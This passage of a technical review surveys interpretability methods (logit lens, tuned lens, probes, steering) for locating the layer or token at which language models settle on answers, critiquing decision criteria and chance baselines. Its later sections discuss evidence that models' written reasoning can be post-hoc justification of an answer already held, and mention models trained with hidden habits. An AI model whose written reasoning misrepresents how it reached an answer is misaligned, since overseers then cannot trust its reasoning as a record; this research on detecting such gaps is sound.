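Nadaf also trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the unsteered states, and tested them on words that weren't in their training data. Each network had a control with randomly reassigned labels, following Hewitt and Liang. The networks recovered the answer in five of the ten unreadable cases. The clearest was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma. At layer 38 of 42, the right letter was in the network's top ten for 91.2% of the inputs, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens at its best layer. The states therefore contained information about the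 answer that the unembedding didn't decode. Nadaf calls the encoding non-linear, but didn't try a full affine map, which might have worked as well.

No decoder tested in the paper could find the answer in the remaining five cases, but this result is not very informative. Three of the cases involve the colours of objects, and with only about eight possible colours, a network can get most answers into its top ten without using any information about the object. Another involves synonyms, where the network may have to produce words that were never answers in its training. The capitals show how serious that limitation is, since the network scored zero on the base version of Gemma even though the logit lens found the capital for 93% of the inputs.

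The same limitation casts doubt on one of the five successes. At layer 2 of the base Llama, the network had the right capital in its top ten for 39.6% of unseen countries, compared with 12.5% for the control. The network can hardly have learned to name capitals it never saw, so many of these hits presumably come from capitals that begin with the same token. They aren't good evidence that the model has retrieved the capital by layer 2.

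The evidence from steering withstands these objections. A single vector, added early, makes a model carry out the same task on many different inputs, even though the words decoded from that vector usually make no sense. For capitals on the instruction-tuned Llama, the vector worked best around layer 5, whereas the logit lens first found the answer at layer 30 in unsteered runs. Steering shows only where the model can respond to an instruction, not where it normally keeps one. Todd and colleagues' vectors are more informative on this point because they come from heads that transmit the task in ordinary prompts with examples. Together, the two studies show that a hidden state can have semantic content, determining which question the model answers, without containing any readable part of the answer.

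### Telling the explanations apart

To test whether an early state contains the answer in an unreadable form or lacks it, an experimenter can block the last position's attention to all earlier positions from that layer onwards and run the rest of the model. If "Paris" disappears from the output, the state didn't contain what the model needed. If the model still outputs "Paris", the necessary information had arrived, but a later MLP may have had to turn "France" into "Paris". A full affine translator, tested on countries outside its training data and compared with a control, can then help to show whether the state already contained the capital.

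Li and Janson's OCA lens blocks new information from later attention but keeps the MLPs. Its output closely matches GPT-2's from around layer 35 of 48, which suggests that the last position has received almost all the information it needs by that depth. At earlier layers, the final answer must be unreadable partly because some information is still missing.

A hidden answer and an instruction have different effects when an experimenter transfers them to new prompts. Suppose the experimenter takes a vector from the France prompt and inserts it while the model processes a prompt that only mentions Italy. The vector should push the model towards "Paris" if it contains that answer, and towards "Rome" if it contains the instruction "name the capital". It's best to try this with many inputs, because a vector may contain some of both.

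Even when the model clearly hasn't computed the answer, the state may contain an instruction. To test this, one can add the state from a prompt with worked examples to a prompt without any and see whether the model starts doing the task. Todd and colleagues did this with the average state at layer 12 of GPT-J, and the model produced antonyms in 24.3% of cases. The function vector built from selected attention heads worked considerably better, so a weak or negative result with a whole hidden state may only mean that the instruction was mixed with too much other information.

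## How the choice of layers changes the apparent moment of decision

Because early layers usually show no readable answer, some researchers skip them and start at a later layer. Researchers also define the decision differently, as the first layer where the answer ranks first, the layer after which it stays first, or the layer where its probability passes a chosen value. These choices can move the apparent moment of decision by more than half the network's depth, even if the readings stay the same.

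### Is there no meaning below layer 15?

According to one rule of thumb, layers below about 15 carry no meaning, so a search for an answer can start there. This is a fair summary of what the logit lens shows in 32-layer models such as the smaller Llamas, in which layer 15 is just short of the middle. The rule probably generalizes from those readings, since no published study seems to have established it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four-option questions. On three of the four datasets, the logit lens's top-ranked option was right about as often as a random guess until layer 18. Wu and colleagues found English words leading in Llama-3's readings from layer 17.

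A rule that counts only layers from 15 onward as meaningful fails for models of other depths. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so none would count. In the 80-layer Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues' readings stayed close to uniform up to layer 40, so a search from layer 15 would still include about 25 uninformative layers.

Another problem with the rule is that a layer can contain information that a lens can't read. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf's task vector for capitals worked best around layer 5. *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, describes classifiers trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The most informative layers were 2 to 7 for properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, and 8 to 12 for relations between two objects. The information is present in these layers, although the model may not use it.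 *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which adapts the logit lens to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, describes layers 5 to 15 as establishing the semantic context and layers 20 to 30 as settling the exact words. This description is nearly the opposite of the rule, but it is weak evidence because it rests on one illustrated example.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares logit-lens readings with steering at the same layers, in models deliberately trained to have a hidden habit. At layer 7, the middle of the network, words related to the habit registered at or below the noise level for nearly every variant, while at layers 14 and 15 the signal was far stronger. Yet steering a model whose habit concerned Italian food worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones. For a model whose habit concerned military submarines, steering worked better at the later layers.

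### Reported onsets

Studies using different lenses and different signs of an answer have found that the answer starts to appear anywhere from a third to more than four fifths of the way through a model. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) run a hidden state through the model's last few layers before the output step, extending the logit-lens variant that keeps only the last layer. They look for the layer where confidence starts to rise, measured as the combined probability of the top few tokens, whatever those tokens are. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructs a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and tracks that word's probability with the logit lens.

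The table counts layers from 1.

| Model | Lens | What appears | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Logit lens, last layer kept | Rising confidence | about 10 of 32 | 31% | Lu and colleagues |
| 12-layer "legible" model | Tuned lens | Contributions towards "worst" | 4 of 12 | 33% | *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Related concepts | not public | 38% | Gurnee and colleagues |
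| Pythia-6.9B | Tuned lens | Single-token fact ranks first | about 15 of 32 | 47% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 80 layers | Logit lens | English version of the answer | 41 of 80 | 51% | Wendler and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens | Steepest rise of the chosen option | 18 of 32 | 56% | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| Llama3-8B | Tuned lens | Single-token fact ranks first | about 20 of 32 | 63% | Gupta and colleagues |
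| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Logit lens, last layer kept | Any interpretable prediction | 21 of 32 | 66% | Belrose and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Logit lens | Steepest rise of the chosen option | 25 of 36 | 69% | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Logit lens | Steepest rise of the chosen option | 32 of 40 | 80% | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| 28-layer model | Logit lens | Probability of the forbidden word | 23 of 28 | 82% | *Semantic Gravity Wells* |
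| 12-layer "legible" model | Logit lens | Contributions towards "worst" | 10 of 12 | 83% | *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logit lens, last layer kept | Rising confidence | about 30 of 36 | 83% | Lu and colleagues |

The three rows for 8-billion-parameter Llama models list layers 10, 18 and 20. The models have nearly the same design, so most of the difference between these layers probably comes from the methods. Confidence can rise at layer 10 before the answer is among the top tokens, and a letter from A to D may become readable at a different depth than the name of a city.

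The largest shift within one model is in the Dickens example, which the paper describes as a shift from layers 9–11 to layer 3, counting from 0. But the comparison changes the token position as well as the lens. The logit-lens readings come from the last position, while the tuned-lens readings come from whichever earlier position looked most relevant to the task, so some of the six-layer shift may be due to the change of position. The example also covers only one prompt, and at layer 3 "worst" is the last of the five tokens listed for the MLP's contribution. Even with the tuned lens, it ranks first only in layers 9 to 11, so anyone who required the answer to rank first would date the decision late with either lens.

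Including one extra layer can shift the onset even further. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Lu and colleagues automatically find where confidence starts to climb by scanning backwards from the last layer until confidence stops falling. This method gives layer 1 with the plain logit lens and layer 14 with the model's last layer included. Judging the curves by eye, they put the start at about layer 10.

### Four definitions of the same moment

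Suppose a 32-layer model answers a four-option question with A, and a lens reads every fourth layer:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A ranks first | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Let $y$ be the answer, $q_l(y)$ its probability in the reading at layer $l$, and $t_l$ the top-ranked token there, with $L$ as the last layer. Four common criteria then give four different results:

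| Criterion | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First time on top | smallest $l$ with $t_l = y$ | layer 4 |
| First time on top in a range that starts at layer 15 | smallest $l \ge 15$ with $t_l = y$ | layer 16 |
| Prediction depth | smallest $l$ with $t_k = t_L$ for every $k \ge l$ | layer 24 |
| Probability threshold of 0.5 | smallest $l$ with $q_l(y) \ge 0.5$ | layer 28 |

The results range from 13% to 88% of the model's depth, even though they all come from the same eight readings. A researcher could report layer 4 to argue that the model decides early, or layer 28 to argue that it decides late. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the result from layer 4 to layer 32. Reading only every fourth layer also adds some uncertainty, since A may have taken its final lead anywhere from layer 21 to layer 24.

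The criteria also fail in different ways. The first-time-on-top criterion counts a lead that lasts only one layer, which may be an accident. Prediction depth ignores such leads but is too sensitive to another token briefly taking the lead in a late layer. If A had led from layer 4 but narrowly lost first place at layer 28, its prediction depth would be 32.

If a probability threshold is used to locate the decision, any bias in the lens affects the result, because a probability of 0.5 at layer 10 may not mean the same as 0.5 at layer 30. A word can also pass the threshold and then become less likely in later layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports that when the model obeys an instruction not to use a word, the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, whereas it keeps rising when the model disobeys. With a low enough threshold, both cases would count as decisions to use the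 word.

The same problem arises when a study averages over many prompts. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) plots logit-lens accuracy for two models that take speech as input. In Kimi-Audio, accuracy first rises above zero at layer 19, climbs sharply at layer 21 and soon approaches 100%, so it makes little difference which point one treats as the moment of decision. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reaches 40% in the middle layers and then climbs steadily from layer 21, so the choice matters a lot.

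### The steepest change

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use a fifth criterion. At each layer, they rank the four options by their logits and compute $\bar r_l$, the average rank of the option that the model finally chooses. The "hard decision layer" is where this rank improves most:

$$l_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_l \big[\bar r_{l-1} - \bar r_l\big]$$

(The paper prints the difference with its terms reversed, which would select the layer where the rank worsens most.) They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

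In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, jumps from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and ends at 86%. The average rank of the eventual answer goes from 2.42 to 1.01, so the model hardly ever changes its choice after that layer. The jump occurs at layer 25 on all four datasets.

The word "decision" describes the jump less well in Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the model's eventual answer still has an average rank of 1.97 after the jump. This means the model later changed its choice on at least 33 of the 100 questions, even if the eventual answer ranked last whenever it wasn't first. The jump happens at layer 18 on three datasets but at layer 23 on the graduate-level SuperGPQA, where accuracy falls from 41% after the jump to 32% at the final layer.

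Any curve that falls from a rank of about 2.5 to a rank of 1 has a steepest step, even if it falls gradually. Finding a hard decision layer therefore means little without knowing how large that step is compared with the rest of the decline. The step also concerns the option's label, and the paper reports that it is sharper with letters or ordinary numerals than with Roman numerals. This suggests that part of what becomes readable at that layer is the link between an answer and its label. The model may well have identified the answer's content earlier.

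### Prediction depth and training difficulty

Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth reflects how hard an example is, and not only how the lens behaves. They compared it with another measure of difficulty, the iteration learned, which is the earliest training step after which the model's top answer to an example no longer changes. If prediction depth reflects difficulty, examples whose top answers settle later in training should also take more layers to settle.

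The team used Pythia 12B, for which 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from training are available. They recorded each checkpoint's answers to multiple-choice questions, then computed prediction depths on the finished model with both lenses. The Spearman correlations for six of the eleven tasks were:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
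| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| LogiQA (logic exams) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The tuned lens gave a positive correlation on all eleven tasks, and a higher one than the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, the logit lens gave a negative correlation, meaning that the model seemed to settle on its prediction in fewer layers for the examples it had learned late. A study of difficulty that used only the logit lens would have reached the opposite conclusion on this task.

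These correlations are good evidence that prediction depth with the tuned lens measures a real property of the examples, though that property may not be difficulty in the ordinary sense. On LogiQA, the correlation was still 0.50 even though the finished model got only 21.4% right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model can't be settling early on easy questions there, because it answers hardly any of the questions better than chance. Both measures seem to track how strongly the model favours its eventual answer, right or wrong. A bias toward a particular option could also contribute, if examples on which the model gives that option settle early both in training and across the layers.

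### Longer prompts

The onset also depends on the prompt. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) prompted the 12-layer GPT-2 with questions, each with three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee used the logit lens to record the layer where the correct token first became the top prediction and the layer from which it remained so.

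The right token typically appeared in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the token first appeared at a similar depth, but the model took many more layers to settle on it. The gap between first appearance and settling was smaller on average when the document came first or last. Measuring only the first appearance would suggest that the document's position makes little difference, while measuring only prediction depth, the layer at which the model settles on the token, would suggest that a middle position delays the decision.

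GPT-2 was also less accurate when the relevant document was in the middle. The extra layers might therefore reflect less certain predictions, where another token can easily rank first for a layer or two, rather than additional computation of the answer. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and they cover only one small model. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an onset measured on short factual prompts applies to prompts of a thousand tokens.

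### Right answers that come and go in GPT-2 Small

On the same Wikipedia text as for the logit lens, Balogh recorded how often the tuned lens was right at each layer of GPT-2 Small, and also at which layer it was right for the first time. Balogh numbers the layers from 0 to 11, so L6 is the seventh of twelve, and "before L6" covers the embedding and the first half of the network:

| First correct reading | Share of tokens |
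|---|---|
| Before L6 | 19.0% |
| L6 to L11 | 27.9% |
| Never | 53.0% |

The lens is right at some layer for 47.0% of tokens, but the model's output is right for only 39.0%. For about 8% of all tokens, a correct reading appeared at some layer but the final output was wrong. The paper labels this column "first lock-in", which is misleading because a correct reading can be lost in later layers. The gap grows gradually. By L5, 19.0% of tokens have had a correct reading and 16.2% have one at that layer, a difference of 2.8 points. By L9 the difference is 5.3 points.

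These figures also show that leaving out the early layers can make decisions appear later than they do when all layers are included. At L6, the tuned lens is right for 19.0% of tokens (the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence). Only 3.4% of tokens have their first correct reading at L6. For the other 15.6%, the lens was already right at an earlier layer. A study that started at L6 would date all 19.0% to that layer and report a burst of decisions there, more than four fifths of which would be due only to the choice of starting layer.

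The early correct predictions are a mixed group. The lens is right for 3.5% of tokens at the embedding, where its prediction can reflect only what usually follows the current token. In one of Balogh's examples, the model predicts "Lincoln" after "Abraham" from L0 onwards. This prediction needs no more context, so it would be odd to discard it for being early. In another example, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at L10.

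The layer where the right token first appears depends heavily on the lens. At L5, the tuned lens is right for 16.2% of tokens and the logit lens for 8.6%. But with both lenses, accuracy rises fastest between L7 and L9, by about five to seven percentage points per layer. In this model, at least, the layers where accuracy rises fastest depend less on the lens than the layer where the right token first appears.

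### How searching many layers inflates the hits

Suppose the layers contain no information about the answer, so that each reading is a random guess among four options. One layer is right 25% of the time. If a study counts a question as solved when any of $k$ layers is right, and the guesses are independent, the chance of a hit is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

If the letter decoded at each layer were an independent random pick from four options, the chance of finding the right letter in at least one layer would be 68% with four layers and 90% with eight. A study that searched eight layers and found the right letter somewhere in 90% of questions would therefore have done no better than chance.

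The criteria differ in how much they suffer from this. If a 32-layer model's readings were random until the last layer, the right option would rank first for the first time at layer 4 on average. Prediction depth would hardly be affected, because a random reading has to match the final answer at the second-to-last layer, then also at the one before it, and so on. The expected gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

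of a layer. The first time on top can thus make a model look as if it decides in the first eighth of its depth when it actually decides at the very end.

Real layers aren't independent, since each one adds only a little to the state, so the chance level can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. If a lens shows A at every layer whatever the question, the chance level is still only 25% after searching all the layers. If the lens's bias drifts from A to B, C and D across the layers, every question gets a hit and the chance level is 100%. Such a drift is quite plausible, because Gupta and colleagues saw option preferences in several models.

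Measuring the chance level is therefore better than calculating it. A simple way is to pair the readings from each question with the correct answer to a different, randomly chosen question and run the same search again. This keeps each layer's bias toward particular letters and the similarity between neighbouring layers, but removes any connection with the right answer. If the search finds the right letter in 90% of questions and the shuffled letter in 85%, only the five-point difference needs explaining. In the invented example, the same check would show whether the probability of 0.40 at layer 4 is informative. It is uninformative if the lens gives A about 0.40 at that layer on every question.

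With an open vocabulary, random guesses almost never hit, but defaults such as "the" do.

Starting the range at a later layer reduces these false hits but can also hide real early answers. In the invented example, starting at layer 15 removes the suspicious lead at layer 4, but it would also remove a genuine one. As with the last ten layers in *The Latin Substrate*, a study that excludes layers below 15 can't find an earlier onset. A finding that models decide in the second half of their layers is informative only if the study could have detected a decision in the first half.

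### The claim that a model commits at layer 7

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make the particularly strong claim that R1-Qwen-1.5B commits to an answer after only a quarter of its layers, and that its written reasoning largely justifies an answer it already has. R1-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. Basu and Chakraborty applied the logit lens to it on 15 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and report that the top-ranked token stabilizes at layer 7 of 28.

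The main difficulty is that the paper doesn't state which token position the states came from. A model passes through all 28 layers for every token it writes. If the states came from the end of the question, the next token is probably the opening word of an explanation, and a stable prediction of "To" or "First" isn't an answer. If they came from the end of the written reasoning, the result is usually already in the text, and the model only has to copy it. Layer 7 doesn't show in either case that the model had the answer before it started writing its reasoning, because a layer number only measures progress within the computation of one token.

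The logit lens is also a poor choice for this family of models. When Lu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, they saw meaningful words only at the last layer. The clean jump in Qwen3-4B is consistent with this, because that study compared only the four option letters, and a letter can lead the other three while thousands of unrelated tokens rank above it. Basu and Chakraborty instead use the top token of the whole vocabulary. Even the four letters didn't separate until 69% of the depth in Qwen3-4B, so stabilization at 25% would be surprising. It could mean that the lens shows the same uninformative token from layer 7 on. If "stabilizes" means prediction depth, this explanation requires the token to persist to the last layer, but Basu and Chakraborty don't define the word when they describe their methods.

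The number is uncertain because it comes from only 15 problems. Even if the token had stabilized by layer 7 on all 15, it could still fail to stabilize by then on up to 18% of similar problems (one-sided 95% confidence bound). The paper reports no spread and no control, such as the layer at which the top token stabilizes on text that poses no problem.

The paper's own behavioural tests also suggest the opposite. In the larger R1-based models, removing one sentence from the written reasoning on GSM8K changed the answer in 91–93% of cases. These models differ from the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they make it hard to treat the layer 7 result as evidence about reasoning models in general. As it stands, the measurement doesn't support the claim. A repeat would have to read the state at the end of the question, look specifically for the first digit of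 the final result, and compare it with the digits of other problems' results.

### Reporting a moment of decision

Researchers should fix the range of layers, the token position and the criterion for a decision before they look at the readings. To exclude early layers, they can choose a cut-off on a separate set of prompts and then keep it. They should report the cut-off as both a layer number and a relative depth, and say whether the count starts from 0 or 1.

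The published plot should still show every layer, not just the chosen range. Readers can then apply a different criterion or check whether the answer already ranked first when the range began, as it did for 15.6% of tokens in GPT-2 Small. Reporting both the first layer where the answer ranks first and the prediction depth is easy. A large gap between them is itself a result, and the exact definition hardly matters if the gap is small.

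Any search over layers needs a chance baseline that goes through the same search. For multiple-choice questions, this can be shuffled answers, and for ordinary text, it can be a lens that always outputs the most frequent token.

The analysis should apply more than one lens to the same prompts. *Surrogate Fidelity* does this on 100 prompts held out from tuned-lens training, and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts because passages from the same prompt aren't independent. The lenses can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the logit lens because it aims to measure how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what the state would become after further processing. The tuned lens comes closer to measuring the latter. A paper that places the decision at layer 10 with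 one lens and layer 4 with the other should report both numbers and explain what each measures.

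## Looking for the answer before the written reasoning

The point at which a model reaches an answer can be located by layer or by position in the text. Within a single forward pass, it is the layer where the answer first appears. But a model that reasons step by step runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, so the point can also be the token where the answer first appears. That may happen while the model is reading the question, or only after it has written part of its reasoning. For example, an answer that first appears at the question mark, in the last layer, is late by layer even though the model hasn't written any reasoning yet.

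Causal masking makes it possible to test whether a model has an answer before it writes its reasoning, because the hidden states at the question's tokens can't depend on anything the model writes afterwards. The experimenter lets the model write its reasoning and final answer, then looks for that answer in the hidden states at the question's tokens. If it is there, the model worked it out or guessed it from the question alone. Failing to find it is weaker evidence, because the lens or probe may have missed it.

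### Answers that are readable in the question

Zahedi and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-3-4B-it with 400 questions of four types and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning:

| Type of question | Correct, out of 100 | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: a science fact or a capital | 80 | 89% | 92% |
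| Multi-hop: a fact about a celebrity's country of birth | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Serial: deduction, or tracking a changing situation | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

In one example, the team asked a model for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens from layer 27. The model writes "Australia" in its reasoning only later. The team chose a landmark outside the capital, since with the Eiffel Tower a lens could show "Paris" just because the tower is there.

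Searching every layer of every token gives a lens hundreds of chances to find the answer by accident. The team therefore ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer to each question. For ordering and state-tracking questions, the wrong answer was something else named in the prompt, such as "hatchback" when the answer was "convertible". A lens that only picked up words from the prompt would find the right and wrong answers equally often. The wrong answer ranked first for at most 5% of the retrieval, multi-hop and serial questions, but for 16–20% of the ordering puzzles, more often than the right answer did.

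This control shows that the lenses detect more than the type of word that would answer the question. It doesn't show how often the model first predicts a wrong answer. For questions about capitals, the wrong answer is arbitrary, such as Lisbon for Madrid, so the control would miss cases where the model first predicted "Sydney" for the Opera House question. The multi-hop result also held for 19 of only 44 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

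A trained probe finds early answers too. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes/no tasks. They read the state at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". On 500 training questions, they averaged the states that led to a final "yes" and those that led to a final "no", and took the difference:

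$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine between its state and $w$. The team shuffled which answer was labelled A and which B, so the probe can't succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the AUC on 500 new questions (the chance that a random "yes" question scores above a random "no" question) and the average change in the models' accuracy when they write out their reasoning:

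| Task | AUC across the five models | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence anachronistic? | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Is the action acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Does the statement fit the clues? | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points |

Each AUC comes from the best layer for that model and task. The team chose that layer using the same 500 test questions, which makes the scores slightly too high.

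A near-perfect probe may be detecting a property of the question rather than a stored answer. For example, one test sentence has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and a model could detect the anachronism while processing the sentence. Cox and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes recover concepts such as plausibility, from which the answer follows. When they decoded the probe directions with the unembedding, they found some fitting words, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, but also fragments such as "awtextra".

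### Problems that seem to need the written steps

The ordering puzzles and the task about clues come from the same collection of logic problems, so the lens and probe results, though from different models, both show that the answers to these problems are hard to find in advance. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answers while writing.

Their own data make this less certain. They took 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer straight away. On the logic task, Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer every time, although the probe had an AUC of only 0.690 on that model. Unless nearly all 50 answers happened to be the same, the model can solve those puzzles without written reasoning. It may work out the answer only at the position where it has to give it, which a probe at the colon can't detect. Oddly, Gemma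 2 9B's answers on this task were the easiest to predict beforehand, even though reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 points, the largest gain of all.

Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison, because every intermediate value is known. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?", with three worked examples that show how to write out the steps. They trained a separate linear classifier for every layer, token position and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the written steps begin:

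| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 1 | 99.7% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The team concludes that the model solves single steps while reading the problem, but does multi-step calculations only during the written reasoning. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters gave similar results on the first problem, except that Llama 3.2 3B reached only 86.5% for B before the reasoning.

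Linear probes can do some arithmetic themselves, which could undermine this result. If a state encodes the sum of its operands as a size $x$ along one direction, a linear classifier can give each digit $d$ the score $d\,x - d^2/2$, which is highest for the digit nearest to $x$. For 2+3, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12. But the actual problems mix plus and minus signs at random, and a linear classifier can't switch between adding and subtracting when the sign and the digits are encoded separately. An accuracy of 99.7% therefore suggests that the model itself has at least combined the signs with the digits.

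In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, a problem whose answer depends on every item. They trained a small network, Tele-Lens, to predict the model's final answer from hidden states inside the written reasoning. Tele-Lens compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands the result for the model's unembedding. On Qwen3-32B, the probability Tele-Lens assigned to the right answer stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.94. On a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained specifically on such tasks, it jumped at the same point, from 0.51 to 0.97.

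This is roughly what one would expect, since missing a single digit can change the answer from "even" to "odd". Without reasoning, both models answer these questions at close to chance. But on everyday knowledge questions, the final answer was often readable from the first few tokens of the reasoning.

### How the layers and the reader affect the result

In the Gemma experiment, answers first became readable with the Jacobian lens at a median layer of 24 for each question type (retrieval, multi-hop and serial). With the logit lens, they became readable one or two layers later. A search that stopped at layer 23 would therefore have missed at least half of the readable answers, and might have led researchers to conclude that the model usually relies on its written steps.

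Looking only at the last layer would also be misleading. Xu and colleagues trained a reader for every layer and found that the final answer was most readable between the middle and the end. They focused on layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in the smaller model, both 75% of the way through. At the start of the reasoning, the last layer has to produce an opening word such as "Okay", so it is an unpromising place to look for an answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

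The arithmetic result depends on a threshold. Kudo and colleagues count a value as solved at the first token where some layer's classifier exceeds 90% accuracy. With a threshold of 50%, both Qwen2.5-7B (54.7%) and the 14-billion-parameter version (72.5%) would count as having solved A before writing anything in the two-step problem. The 7B model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it has the answer on about half the problems or partial information on all of them.

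The result depends just as much on the type of reader. The lenses in the Gemma experiment were not trained on the questions and must rank the answer above every other token in the vocabulary. A probe for yes/no answers only has to separate two groups of states, and it can use any difference between them, even one that doesn't resemble a word. A logit lens might therefore fail to find the answer at the colon where such a probe reaches an AUC of 0.99, and both results could be correct.

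Xu and colleagues interpret their early readings as a vague "gist" of the answer because they are less accurate than the answers the same model gives when told to skip its reasoning. This is a fair reason to doubt that the model has a precise plan. However, a model that must answer immediately prepares to output the answer, while a model about to reason prepares the first words of its reasoning. This difference could explain part of the accuracy gap, as could information that the reading method fails to extract.

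### Why an early answer may still be a guess

An answer that a lens can decode may play no part in the model's later computation. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case with prompts like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens decodes "Texas" at "Dallas" from layer 6, and again at the last token from layer 23. When the team swapped "Texas" for "California" at the city token, the model answered "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of U.S. cities, such swaps produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while the same swap at the last token did so at most 8% of the time. Although the lens decodes the state at both tokens, the model uses the copy at the city token to work out the capital.

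In some of their arithmetic problems, Kudo and colleagues included an equation that the answer didn't require, and the worked examples made that clear. Qwen2.5-7B still calculated the equation's value, and the probes read it with 99.1% accuracy before the written reasoning began.

Even an answer that the model would otherwise use may give way to its reasoning. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small changes to a model's written reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronism task, the models then changed their answer in 52–78% of cases, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. An answer can therefore be readable in advance and still be open to revision. (The edited reasoning is someone else's, of course. It shows that the models follow misleading text, and it leaves open how often their own reasoning changes their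 minds.)

Cox and colleagues also tested whether their probe directions affect the answer. At the probe's best layer, they added $\alpha w$ to the state at every token after the prompt, with $\alpha$ between $-20$ and $20$. This changed answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length perpendicular to $w$. Some of the resulting arguments were coherent but relied on invented facts. One answer to a sports question, for example, was based on the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others included the correct facts but then contradicted them. But steering often just damaged the reasoning. The judging model classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered responses as both factually wrong and illogical.

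The steering results don't establish that the early answer determined the final one. Steering begins after the colon, so it doesn't change the state that the probe read, and it continues through the answer, where it may push directly towards "yes" or "no". The paper acknowledges that it can't separate these effects. With gpt-oss-20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering hardly did better than the random direction, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9.

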